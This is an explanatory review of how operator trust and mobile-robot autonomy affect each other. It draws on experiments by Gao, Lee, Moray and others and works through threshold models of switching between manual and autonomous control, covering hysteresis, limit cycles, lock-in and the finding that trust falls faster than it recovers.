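# Stability, oscillation and hysteresis in the feedback between robot autonomy and operator trust

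## Operator trust, robot autonomy and the feedback between them

A mobile robot that can navigate by itself usually still has an operator who supervises it and can take over the controls. How much work the operator leaves to the robot depends partly on trust, which depends partly on how well the robot has performed so far. Autonomy and trust therefore affect each other in a feedback loop. This loop can settle into a sensible division of labour, oscillate between robot and human control, or leave the robot permanently idle.

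In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) analysed trials of a simulated search for disaster victims. Pairs of operators watched the camera pictures from 24 robots and marked on a map any victims they saw. The building held 34 victims, and each trial lasted 25 minutes. A path-planning program steered the robots by default, but an operator could take over any one of them and drive it by hand (teleoperation).

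Performance affects operators' trust, which affects how much they drive the robots themselves, which in turn affects performance. Operators complained that the planner sent robots back to places they had already searched, sometimes several times, while other places went unexplored. Many said in interviews that they could not trust it. Operators spent more time driving in later trials than in earlier ones. This changed performance, because the fewest victims were found in the trials with the least manual driving. Trials with the most manual driving did no better than those with a moderate amount, though, and their operators reported greater time pressure. The new results then gave operators fresh grounds for trust or distrust.

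Gao and colleagues inferred the fall in trust from the interviews and the driving times, not from trust ratings. The building plan stayed the same across the three trials, so growing familiarity with it may also explain some of the extra driving.

### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

Trust here means the operator's expectation that the robot will do the task well, written as a number T between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the robot. The two are easy to confuse, and researchers do not all distinguish them in the same way. For example, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as the extent of a supervisor's willingness to delegate, which falls between an expectation and an action.

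In *Trust in automation*, the review usually cited on this point, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between. Many factors can intervene between trust and reliance. Separating the two makes it possible to describe an operator who trusts the robot but still drives because setting up the autonomous mode would take longer than the job itself, or one who distrusts the robot but lets it carry on because they have too much else to do.

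There is some evidence of this gap in robots. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people take a robot through a demanding course while its autonomous mode became unreliable for stretches at a time. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed those data for participants who changed the robot's mode after a warning about a wrong turn. More warnings before switching went with lower trust on a questionnaire afterwards (a correlation of −0.40) but with more time spent in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and took the easier way of driving. More time in an unreliable autonomous mode may also produce more warnings. Either way, time in autonomous mode would have been a poor measure of trust.

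Self-confidence, the operator's trust in their own manual skill, matters as much as trust in the robot. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, make the operator's preference the difference between the two:

preference = trust − self-confidence.

For example, with invented numbers, an operator whose trust in a robot is 0.6 will lean towards relying on it if their self-confidence is 0.4, but towards controlling the same robot manually if their self-confidence is 0.8. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

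The mode is autonomous when the robot has control and manual when the operator does. An allocation rule uses trust to choose the mode or to set each one's share of control, and either a person or software may apply it. Two modes are a simplification. In the experiment with the unreliable robot, the alternative to full autonomy was a shared mode in which the person and the robot both contributed to the steering. Trust can also differ between parts of the same robot. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven ground robots, points out that an operator may trust a robot's terrain mapping and distrust its path planning.

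### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator leaves a task to automation that cannot do it properly and often stops checking. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and they observed that false alarms are a common cause. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without enough regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Below, disuse has a slightly narrower meaning, the failure to use automation that would do the task better than the operator.

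Lee and See give examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. For ground robots, *Tele-Traversability* lists disuse, frequent overrides and excessive monitoring as results of distrust.

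Operators' trust should match what the robot can do, a match that researchers call calibration, so low trust is appropriate when the robot performs poorly. The search operators who took over from a poor planner were right to do so, at least up to a moderate amount of driving. Because a robot's abilities change with terrain, wear and software, trust has to keep up with them to stay calibrated. An operator whose trust lags well behind these changes can rely on the robot after it has developed a fault, then refuse to use it after the repair.

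### Feedback, with a thermostat as the example

A thermostat illustrates most of the control ideas needed to understand the trust loop. It compares a room's temperature with a target, turning the heater on when the room is too cold and off once it has warmed up. This is correcting, or negative, feedback, because a departure from the target causes a change that reduces the departure. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that warmth turned the heater on, a room slightly above the target would get hotter and one slightly below it would get colder. This is reinforcing, or positive, feedback, which enlarges any small initial difference.

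An equilibrium is a state with no tendency to change. A room's temperature is in equilibrium when the heater supplies as much heat as the walls lose. The equilibrium is stable if the temperature returns to its earlier value after someone opens a window for a minute, and unstable if even a slight draught makes the temperature move away from that value permanently.

Corrective feedback can cause oscillation if it acts late. A thermostat, for example, might set a heater's power in proportion to the gap between the target and present temperatures. The gain is the power it adds for each degree of gap. Radiators take time to warm and cool, so the heat entering the room depends on a temperature reading from some minutes earlier. This delay does little harm at low gain, but at high gain the radiator is still very hot when the room reaches the target, so the temperature overshoots. The thermostat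 then cuts the power, again too late, and the room gets too cold. These oscillations may die away, or they may grow until the heater reaches its power limits and then repeat at a constant size without any outside disturbance, which engineers call a limit cycle.

Cheaper thermostats only switch the heater on and off. If a thermostat did both at exactly 20 °C, tiny fluctuations around that temperature would make it click back and forth continually. This is called chattering, and manufacturers prevent it by using two thresholds. If the heater comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C, for example, then at 20 °C it could be either on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. This dependence of the present mode on past modes is hysteresis, and the two degrees between the thresholds are the hysteresis band.

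People may have something like a hysteresis band too. In the model by Gao and Lee the operator abandons automation only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and goes back to it only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. They compared the model with records of 24 people running a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, who tended to spend either all or none of each four-minute trial in automatic control. With the margin at zero the simulated operators swapped modes frequently within a trial, which the real ones did not. That is indirect evidence, since it comes from the fit of a model with several adjustable quantities. (Lee and See use the word hysteresis in a related but different sense, for a delayed response of trust that depends on the direction of the change.)

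### Trust as part of a closed loop

Lee and See explicitly described trust and reliance as a closed loop, and much of their account concerns reinforcing feedback. An operator who does not trust a system is unlikely to use it, and so gets little evidence that could build trust. Operators who trust automation highly check it less often, so they miss occasional faults and their trust may keep rising. A small initial difference in trust can therefore have a large effect, leading one operator to use the automation and come to trust it more while another stays with manual control and comes to trust it less.

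They also argued that trust that is slow to follow the automation's current capability acts as a time delay in the loop and leads to an unstable pattern of reliance. To show that trust is slow, they cited experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, in which trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the repair. The claim about instability is more an inference from control theory than an experimental finding.

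In their computer model of the search experiment, Gao and colleagues instead made the feedback self-correcting. The simulated operator judges the planner by comparing the rate at which victims are found with the rate the operator expected. A disappointing rate lowers trust, so the operator drives by hand more. This finds more victims, and the better rate restores some of the trust. Trust recovers only because the model assumes that the operator gives the planner credit for victims that human driving helped to find. That assumption is debatable, since an operator who judged the planner separately from the driving would have no reason to trust the planner more.

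Whether the loop corrects or reinforces depends heavily on what the operator can learn about the robot while not using it. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe all the time from automation that they can judge only by using it. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is working even while ignoring its information, but the only way to find out whether a photocopier sorts pages correctly is to let it sort some. A robot's autonomous driving is usually more like the photocopier. In this respect the loop differs from a thermostat, which keeps measuring the room's temperature even when the heater is off.

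The search model also suggests how fast trust changes. Gao and colleagues divided most of the trials into three groups by the amount of manual driving and fitted each group with its own initial trust and time constant, the time trust needs to cover roughly two thirds of the distance to a new level. The time constants were 30, 60 and 90 minutes. These values come from fitting the model to the driving records, not from measuring trust. Even the shortest is longer than a 25-minute trial, so in the model trust was still changing when the trial ended, and the experiment could hardly have shown where it would settle.

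### Who changes the mode

In all the cases so far, the operator switches by hand. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) studied a recent example in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Participants who were busy with a second task could send a delivery robot out alone or drive it themselves, and they were more likely to send it out alone when their trust was high.

In the other version of the loop, software estimates the operator's trust and changes the mode for them. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, give the standard terms, calling a system adaptable if the human controls the changes and adaptive if the system does. The adaptive version adds a continually updated estimate of trust, based on the operator's behaviour, reports or body signals. The software acts on this estimate even when it is late or wrong. Williams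 and colleagues built such an estimator from data on 51 people supervising a simulated group of search robots, aiming to track trust while rarely asking about it. They did not let the estimate control the robots, and an estimator can make the loop oscillate only if it also switches modes.

In some systems, both the operator and the software can switch the robot's level of autonomy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested one on a real robot in an exercise based on disaster response and encountered what they call conflict for control between the operator and the software. Panagopoulos and Petousakis (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, reported fewer such conflicts in simulation with a switcher that accounts for the operator's state and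 intent. Software that switched levels based on an estimate of the operator's trust would presumably face the same conflict whenever the operator disagreed with it.

A result about one version may not hold for the other. Slow human trust and a slow software estimate are different delays with different remedies, and the software may chatter even when the operator does not. The later sections therefore state which version each result concerns.

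### Two meanings of stability

Writers on this subject use "stability" for two properties. The first concerns the robot's motion, which is stable if its speed, position and heading stay within bounds through every handover of control. When control passes from the robot to a person in the middle of a turn, the steering command may jump, and the robot may lurch or begin to weave. Rapid switching can make the motion grow without limit even when the robot would be steady under either controller alone, so some proofs require a minimum time between switches.

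The other property is whether trust, T, approaches a steady value and the control mode stops switching. Neither property guarantees the other. Control of a slow robot on flat ground can keep switching between the operator and the robot every few seconds without making its motion dangerous. Even when trust is steady, a single badly timed handover may put the vehicle into a ditch. Settling can also be a bad outcome, as when nobody ever uses a capable robot.

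Even within the second meaning, a claim may cover only part of the loop. Williams and colleagues describe their fitted model of trust as stable, but they imposed stability as a condition when they fitted it. This condition keeps trust from diverging for a given record of robot performance. It does not establish what would happen once trust affected how the robots were used and so changed that record.

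## A simple model of the loop and its four outcomes

The two-mode model below needs only six numbers to describe a loop that can settle, switch back and forth for ever, or leave a robot idle. It is an illustration, with values invented to keep the arithmetic easy. It separates the conditions that lead to each outcome, which are hard to tell apart in an experiment where trust, skill and robot performance all change together. Its structure resembles a model published by Gao and Lee, who did compare theirs with people's behaviour.

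### Two modes and two thresholds

In autonomous mode the operator can watch the robot's results, and trust T moves towards P, the level that those results support. In manual mode the robot produces no new results, so T drifts towards T0, the operator's prior belief about what such a robot can do. The speed in each mode is proportional to the distance still to go:

autonomous mode: dT/dt = a(P − T)

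manual mode: dT/dt = b(T0 − T)

Here dT/dt is the rate at which trust changes, and a and b set how quickly it follows its target. If a is 0.1 per minute, trust covers about 63% of the distance to P in ten minutes, 63% of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. Starting from a level T1, trust after t minutes in autonomous mode is

T(t) = P + (T1 − P)e^(−at).

The formula for manual mode is the same, with T0 and b in place of P and a.

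Control passes to the operator when T falls below a threshold L, and returns to the robot when T rises above a higher threshold H. Between the two, whoever has control keeps it. The operator may apply this rule mentally, or software may apply it to an estimate of the operator's trust. In the model, this estimate has no error or delay, so any oscillation comes from the rule and from how trust changes, not from measurement.

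The drift in manual mode is the least secure assumption. Operators might gradually forget a disappointing run and fall back on their general opinion of robots. They might also credit the robot with results they helped to produce, as in the search model by Gao and colleagues, where trust recovers while people drive. Or trust might not change at all (b = 0), in which case manual mode never ends.

### Which mode can sustain itself

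Autonomous mode sustains itself if P is above L, because trust then approaches P without falling to L, the threshold for a takeover. Manual mode sustains itself if T0 is below H, because trust then never rises to H, the level at which the robot gets control back. These two conditions give four combinations. The examples in the table use L = 0.55 and H = 0.65.

| Autonomous mode sustains itself | Manual mode sustains itself | Outcome | Illustrative values |
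|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (P above L) | No (T0 above H) | The loop ends in autonomous mode | P = 0.8, T0 = 0.8 |
| No (P below L) | Yes (T0 below H) | The loop ends in manual mode | P = 0.4, T0 = 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | History decides | P = 0.7, T0 = 0.5 |
| No | No | The loop cycles for ever | P = 0.4, T0 = 0.8 |

In the first two rows, the loop settles after at most one switch, whatever the initial level of trust. Settling in manual mode is the right result if the robot is worse than the operator. The model does not show whether it is, because it includes no measure of the operator's skill, except to the extent that someone considered that skill when setting the thresholds.

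In the third row, a robot whose work supports a trust of 0.7 may stay in use permanently or never be used. Suppose it is in use and trust has settled at 0.7 when a fault cuts the level its performance supports to 0.3. Trust takes 10 ln(0.4/0.25), or about 4.7 minutes, to fall to 0.55. If someone repairs the fault after four minutes, trust returns to 0.7 and the robot keeps working. If the repair takes five minutes, the operator has already taken over, trust falls to 0.5, and the robot stays idle although it works as well as before. Only something from outside the loop can end this outcome, called lock-in.

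History matters here even without a hysteresis band. With a single threshold at 0.6 and the same P and T0, an operator whose trust starts at 0.61 uses the robot and ends with a trust of 0.7, while one who starts at 0.59 drives by hand and ends at 0.5. Lee and See argue that a small initial difference in trust can have a large effect, as it does in this example. A band adds to the effect because an operator whose trust is anywhere between L and H can end up in either mode.

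Neither test contains the rates a and b. As long as P stays constant, an operator who loses trust faster than they regain it reaches the same outcome as one who loses and regains it equally fast, but takes a different amount of time to get there.

### The period of the cycle

The cycle in the fourth row occurs only if the robot performs worse than the operator expects. While the robot works, trust falls towards 0.4, and the operator takes over when it reaches 0.55. While the robot is idle, trust recovers towards 0.8, and the operator hands control back when it reaches 0.65. Trust then starts to fall again.

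To find how long this takes, set T1 = H in the formula for autonomous mode and solve for the time at which T = L. The manual phase follows in the same way, from L up to H. Adding the two phases gives the period:

period = (1/a) ln[(H − P)/(L − P)] + (1/b) ln[(T0 − L)/(T0 − H)].

With P = 0.4, T0 = 0.8, L = 0.55, H = 0.65 and both rates at 0.1 per minute, each logarithm is ln(0.25/0.15), or about 0.51. Each phase therefore lasts 5.1 minutes, and the result is a limit cycle with a period of about 10 minutes.

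The cycle's period is inversely proportional to the rates. Gao and colleagues' middle estimate of the time constant for the search operators was 60 minutes, which corresponds to a sixth of the speed assumed here. If both modes ran at that speed, the cycle would take about 61 minutes. A 25-minute trial would show less than half of it, and an observer could easily mistake the cycle for a steady loss or gain of trust.

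Halving the band about its centre, to L = 0.575 and H = 0.625, cuts the period to about 5 minutes. For narrow bands in this example, the period in minutes is close to 100 times the width of the band, so a width of 0.01 gives one minute and a width of 0.001 gives six seconds. At zero width the formula gives a period of zero. In practice, software with a single threshold would switch as often as it checked the estimate, which is called chattering. Trust would stay very close to 0.6 and each side would have control about half the time, so the chattering would not be visible in a log of average trust and average use.

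Widening the band slows the cycle, which takes 73 minutes with thresholds of 0.41 and 0.79. Lowering L to 0.4 or less stops the cycle, but only because the operator tolerates the robot's poor performance indefinitely. Raising H to 0.8 or more also stops it, but leaves the robot idle. A designer choosing a band therefore has to consider where the loop will stop as well as how often it will switch.

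### Evidence for the assumptions

A study by Williams and colleagues gives some support to the assumption about how trust approaches a new level. For each of 51 participants, they fitted one model that predicts the next value of trust from only its present value and the robots' performance, and another that also uses the previous value. Including the previous value made little difference to the predictions for any participant, although the rates at which trust fell and rose varied between people. The robots kept searching throughout the study, so the result supports the equation for autonomous mode but has little bearing on the one for manual mode.

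Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a related model to 16 people in a driving simulator, who could turn the automation on or off as they passed through construction zones. The model uses the same simple type of equation for trust, perceived risk and mental workload, and road difficulty drives all three. In the model, the driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. For 13 of the 16 people, the fitted model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. It was less accurate when predicting the second half of a drive from the first. Among the seven people with the best fits, it still predicted more than 80% of choices correctly for four, but only about 40% or fewer for two others.

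Jeevanandam and Jain's model has single thresholds and no band. It also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, though they plan to relax this in future work. Trust therefore affects reliance, but reliance doesn't affect trust, so there is no feedback loop. On an unchanging road, the driver would always settle into the same mode regardless of what had happened before. A self-sustaining cycle or lock-in is possible only if trust changes differently in the two modes.

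Other models of trust would change the outcomes. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Akash and colleagues (2017) in which recent experience and a fixed expectation affect trust at the same time. In the two-mode model they act at different times. If both acted with equal strength in autonomous mode, trust in the cycling example would move toward 0.6 instead of 0.4. That is above the lower threshold, so the cycle would stop with the poor robot in control. The review also covers a model by Guo and Yang (2021) in which trust becomes more stable as a person gains experience with the automation. The rate a would then shrink, and each cycle would take longer than the last.

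Trust itself may also have hysteresis. In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose a conceptual model in which trust follows a loop between distrust and a well-calibrated level, and the longer it has stayed at either end, the harder it is to move. In the two-mode model, by contrast, trust has no memory beyond its present value, and the hysteresis is in the switching rule. The two could look alike to an observer, since in both cases an operator would be slow to return to a repaired robot. However, Unrein and colleagues assume that the person must keep working with the system even when they distrust it, so the system, unlike an idle robot, has a chance to regain trust.

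### Gao and Lee's model of reliance

Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, a psychological account of a single choice, in which a person's preference builds up as their attention moves between the possible consequences. Their two main changes were to make preference settle at the real difference between the two options and to let each choice affect the information available for the next one.

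The model works in steps, numbered n. At each step the operator has a belief B about the capability C of the automation, and a separate belief about their own capability in manual control. Each belief changes in one of two ways:

with information: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b1)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

without information: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b0)[B(0) − B(n−1)]

The number b1 describes how well the display conveys capability. At b1 = 1 the belief matches the previous step's capability exactly, and at b1 = 10 it covers only a tenth of the gap in one step. The number b0 sets how slowly a belief returns to its starting value, B(0), when there is nothing to observe. These two lines do the same job as the autonomous and manual equations above, with B(0) in the place of T0. (Despite the similar letters, b1 and b0 are divisors, whereas b in the two-mode model is a rate.)

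Trust, T, then follows the belief about the automation, BA, and self-confidence, SC, follows the belief about manual control, BM:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s·BA(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + s·BM(n) + ε(n)

preference(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

The weight s lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that trust and self-confidence change slowly. The random term ε, with variance σ², stands for everything else that affects them. An operator in automatic control switches to manual when preference falls below −θ, and switches back when it rises above +θ.

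Expressed as levels of trust, the lower threshold is SC − θ and the upper one is SC + θ. If self-confidence were fixed at 0.6 and θ were 0.05, the thresholds would be 0.55 and 0.65, as in the worked example. In Gao and Lee's model, though, self-confidence also changes, and both thresholds move with it. So an operator may take over because the robot has got worse or because they have become more confident in their own driving.

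In an example without the random terms, trust and belief both start at 1, b1 = 2, s = 0.5, and the automation's capability suddenly drops to 0. Belief falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three steps. Trust falls more slowly, to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.31. If self-confidence stays at 0.6, an operator with θ = 0 takes over at the second step and one with θ = 0.27 at the third. An operator with θ = 0.7 never takes over, even though the automation has failed completely, because trust would have to fall below −0.1.

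### The pasteurisation experiment

Gao and Lee took their data on the 24 plant operators from a study by See (2002). The operators controlled two pumps and a heater, and had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began in automatic control, which the operator could turn off at any time. The second and third days each began with six trials without faults, followed by ten in which faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. Half the operators faced the faults in automatic control first, and the other half faced those in manual control first. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while the others heard unrelated noise.

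Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials and compared the simulated and real distributions of the proportion of each trial spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% and 77% of the variance in the two noise conditions, and 77% and 79% in the two sound conditions.

Changing only the threshold θ made the same model of trust produce chattering, sensible switching or a mode that never changed. For operators who heard the informative sound and met the manual faults first, the fit was 79% with θ = 0.27. With θ = 0, the simulated operators swapped constantly and the fit dropped to 6%. With θ = 0.7, they never changed their first choice and the fit was 4%.

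The published values needed to reproduce these runs do not quite agree. Gao and Lee set the threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation of the random variation in preference, using 1.9 for the good fit and 5 for the permanent choice. Thresholds of 0.27 and 0.7 follow if σ is 0.1, but they give 0.1 as the value of σ², which would make the thresholds about 0.85 and 2.2. The multiples are probably safer to use. Gao and Lee also assumed more random variation in the noise conditions, where the same multiple would give a threshold above 0.27.

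Other parts of the model mattered much less to the fit. Removing all inertia from trust and self-confidence, by setting s = 1, reduced the fit only from 79% to 77%. Assuming a perfectly clear display, with b1 = 1, gave 80%, slightly better than the value Gao and Lee chose because the real display was not perfect. The records of use therefore provide little evidence about how slowly trust moves. They do count against trust that never responds, because the fit fell to 38% with s = 0, where trust ignores the automation's actual capability.

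The drift towards a prior belief, on which the endless cycle depends, has even less support. The parameter b0 sets how slowly an unobserved belief returns to its starting value. It returns at once when b0 is 1, slowly when b0 is 50, and hardly at all when b0 is ten billion. Changing b0 from 1 to either of the larger values altered the fit by at most 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. Because every trial began in automatic control, Gao and Lee assumed that operators could always judge the automation, so this small effect concerned only beliefs about manual control. Operators saw the automation working every four minutes, so the experiment could not have shown what happens to trust in a machine that nobody uses.

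Trust ratings provide a separate check on the model because Gao and Lee fitted it to participants' use of the automation, not to their ratings. In the sound condition with manual faults first, the simulated values correlated at 0.90 with six participants' average reported trust and at 0.86 with their self-confidence. In the noise condition with manual faults first, the correlation was 0.89 for trust but only 0.47 for self-confidence, largely because one person's self-confidence collapsed when the faults began. With automatic faults first, the correlations were 0.73 for trust and 0.82 for self-confidence.

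The simulations also reproduced the all-or-nothing pattern of use. The chance of using automatic control rose steeply with preference, along an S-shaped curve. Gao and Lee's fitted equation gives a chance of about 11% when self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.5, 61% when the two are equal and 95% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5. The middle figure is above half because the model starts with a bias towards automation.

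### Automation that operators can judge only by using it

Gao and Lee then used the model to compare automation whose capability is always visible with automation whose capability is visible only during use. Manual capability stayed constant. The automation was better than manual control when it worked properly and worse during a series of faults.

The two kinds produced the same pattern of reliance until the faults ended. In both cases, inertia then kept many simulated operators in manual control. Operators who could see that the automation had recovered went back to using it, while the others were more likely to stay in manual control.

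In the two-mode model this would be permanent if T0 were below H. Gao and Lee's operators could slowly recover, because an unobserved belief returns to its starting value. With b0 = 50, the belief covers a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step, so it takes about 34 steps to recover halfway. The operator eventually tries the automation again only if that starting belief was high enough to carry preference past the threshold.

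The comparison is a simulation and involved no new experiment. Gao and Lee suggest that it may help explain a conflict in earlier findings. Trust in an automatic pump controller had not fully recovered after its reliability improved, whereas people in other studies had gone back to automation without delay. The studies also differed in other ways.

They also point out several limits of the model. It takes the true capabilities of the machine and the operator as known inputs, although there is no agreed way to measure them and a single number may not describe a complex system. Equating capability with the absence of faults could fail where disturbances in the surroundings matter more, as they often do for outdoor robots. The model has only two modes, while many systems have more. It has six parameters, five of them free, and Gao and Lee chose the values partly by searching for a good fit to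 the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit does not show how many other patterns a model could have fitted equally well, and they call for tests on a wider range of tasks.

### Reversing the direction of the rule

All these rules give the robot control when trust is high. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) uses the opposite rule, switching from autonomous to manual planning once the operator has developed enough trust.

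Their robots divide a map into square cells and have to visit a set of goals. The autonomous planner avoids every cell that contains any part of an obstacle, so it often takes a long detour even when a robot could fit through a gap. A human can draw a shorter route through the gap, but it is riskier because the map may be incomplete. The robot steers itself along the route whoever planned it, so the operator needs to trust the robot more for the manual plan than for the cautious automatic one. This explains the direction of the rule.

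Reversing the rule in the two-mode model turns every outcome in the table into its opposite. If the operator takes over above H and the robot regains control below L, autonomous mode sustains itself when P is below H, and manual mode does so when T0 is above L. With P = 0.4 and T0 = 0.8, which produced a cycle before, either mode can now last indefinitely, depending on history. The outcome used to depend on history when P = 0.7 and T0 = 0.5, but these values now produce a cycle of about 22 minutes if the rates stay the same. In this cycle, a robot that performs well gains the operator's trust, loses its planning role as a result, and regains it once that trust has faded.

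The real planner switches control differently from this sketch. It responds to a rise in estimated trust since the previous time step, not to a high level of trust, and prompts the operator to plan for the robot with the largest rise above a set threshold. The operator can refuse. Control returns to the autonomous planner when the robot comes too close to an obstacle or leaves the obstacle area, regardless of the operator's trust. Wang and colleagues prove that the robots will eventually reach every goal under several assumptions, including that the operator always gives back control within a finite time. The proof does not limit how often control may switch before then.

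They demonstrated the planner in a simulation with three robots and a human operator. At time step 124, estimated trust in the third robot rose by more than the threshold of 0.05, and the operator drew a new path for it. At step 246, the robot met an unknown obstacle on that path, the trust estimate fell, and the software reassigned one of the third robot's goals to the first robot. The operator later guided the first robot between obstacles to its remaining goals. The second robot stayed in autonomous mode throughout.

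The demonstration shows that the switching works as designed, but it is weak evidence about human trust. Wang and colleagues estimated trust partly from the operator's reports of whether it had risen or fallen, but they told the operator which change to report for which event. For example, the operator was to report a gain when a robot reached a goal and a loss when an obstacle forced a robot to change its path.

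## Why trust falls faster than it recovers

In the two-mode model, trust rises and falls at the same speed within a mode. But in experiments where people rate their trust after every task, one failure usually lowers it by more than one success raises it. This asymmetry can leave the operator of a reliable robot with less trust than the robot's record justifies, which makes the operator more likely to take over. The size of the asymmetry depends on how researchers measure it, and not everyone shows it.

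### Faults in a simulated plant

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

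Lee and Moray then fitted a model in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. The dependence on earlier trust produces inertia. If 60% of any change carried over to the next trial, for example, a fault that lowered trust by 0.30 would still be lowering it by 0.18 one trial later and by about 0.11 after two. (These numbers are invented.)

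Lee's (1992) thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Moray, reported four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. The second also examined self-confidence, and a time-series model that combined it with trust and each person's bias for or against automation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the automatic controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. Gao and Lee's model centres on the same comparison.

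In the fourth experiment, Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, so they would have gathered more evidence about a distrusted controller as long as it was still running.

Inertia delays both losses and gains of trust, while asymmetry makes one larger than the other. An experiment with two faults in 50 trials cannot show whether people react strongly to failures in particular or to any rare event.

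### Early and late failures

The timing of a failure also seems to matter for mobile robots. In the experiment with the demanding course, Desai and colleagues found that drops in reliability affected trust and how often and when participants switched modes. Their statistical analysis linked trust more strongly to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. Models in which only the robot's performance changes trust, including most of those below, therefore leave out an important factor, the operator's own actions.

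A single questionnaire at the end of a run is a poor way to study how the timing of failures affects trust. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) pointed out that it hides changes during the run, is less sensitive to inertia, and may give too much weight to the first and last events. Unrein and colleagues cite this study as showing that errors at the start of an interaction alter trust more than errors after a long period of use. An operator who sees an early failure has seen few successes to weigh against it. Two robots with the same number of failures could therefore be used differently if one failed in the first minutes and its operator took over.

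### Single successes and single failures

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every trial and made failures much more common. Their 75 participants each looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials. In each trial, participants first chose which of two pictures they had seen before, and an automated aid then recommended one of the two. They made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

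This procedure separates the aid's performance from the person's ability and from the final result. Two of the eight possible combinations were too rare to analyse. The other six gave these average changes in trust:

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
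| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Among people who were wrong both times, a bad recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a good one raised it by 1.6. Among people who were right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. A bad recommendation therefore changed trust roughly two and a half to three times as much as a good one. The rarity of failures cannot fully explain this difference, because the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials.

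The changes in trust also depended on the person's own answers. A bad recommendation reduced trust more when the person followed it and got the answer wrong than when they kept their own correct answer. A good recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed what the person already thought. If robot operators react in the same way, a robot that does easy work well will gain trust slowly, and a failure that the operator catches in time will reduce trust less than one that has consequences.

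The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of individual changes in trust, but less reliable aids produced more of the large losses. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%.

Yang and colleagues used a simple memory task that took most participants about nine minutes, and the aid made a recommendation on every trial whether or not the person wanted one. The results show how trust changes when people can always see the automation's work, but have little bearing on trust in an idle robot.

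### How asymmetry lowers average trust

A small calculation shows what asymmetry does to the trust in a reliable robot. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a success closes a fraction u of the gap between present trust and complete trust, while a failure removes a fraction d of present trust:

success: T rises by u(1 − T)

failure: T falls by d × T

If the robot succeeds with probability p, average trust stops changing when the expected gain, pu(1 − T), equals the expected loss, (1 − p)dT. Solving for T gives

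average trust = pu / [pu + (1 − p)d].

If a robot succeeds nine times in ten and u = d = 0.1, average trust settles at 0.90, which matches the robot's reliability. If d is 0.5 instead, average trust settles at 0.64, although the robot is just as reliable. At a fixed reliability, the average depends only on the ratio of d to u, so halving both would make trust change more slowly without changing the average.

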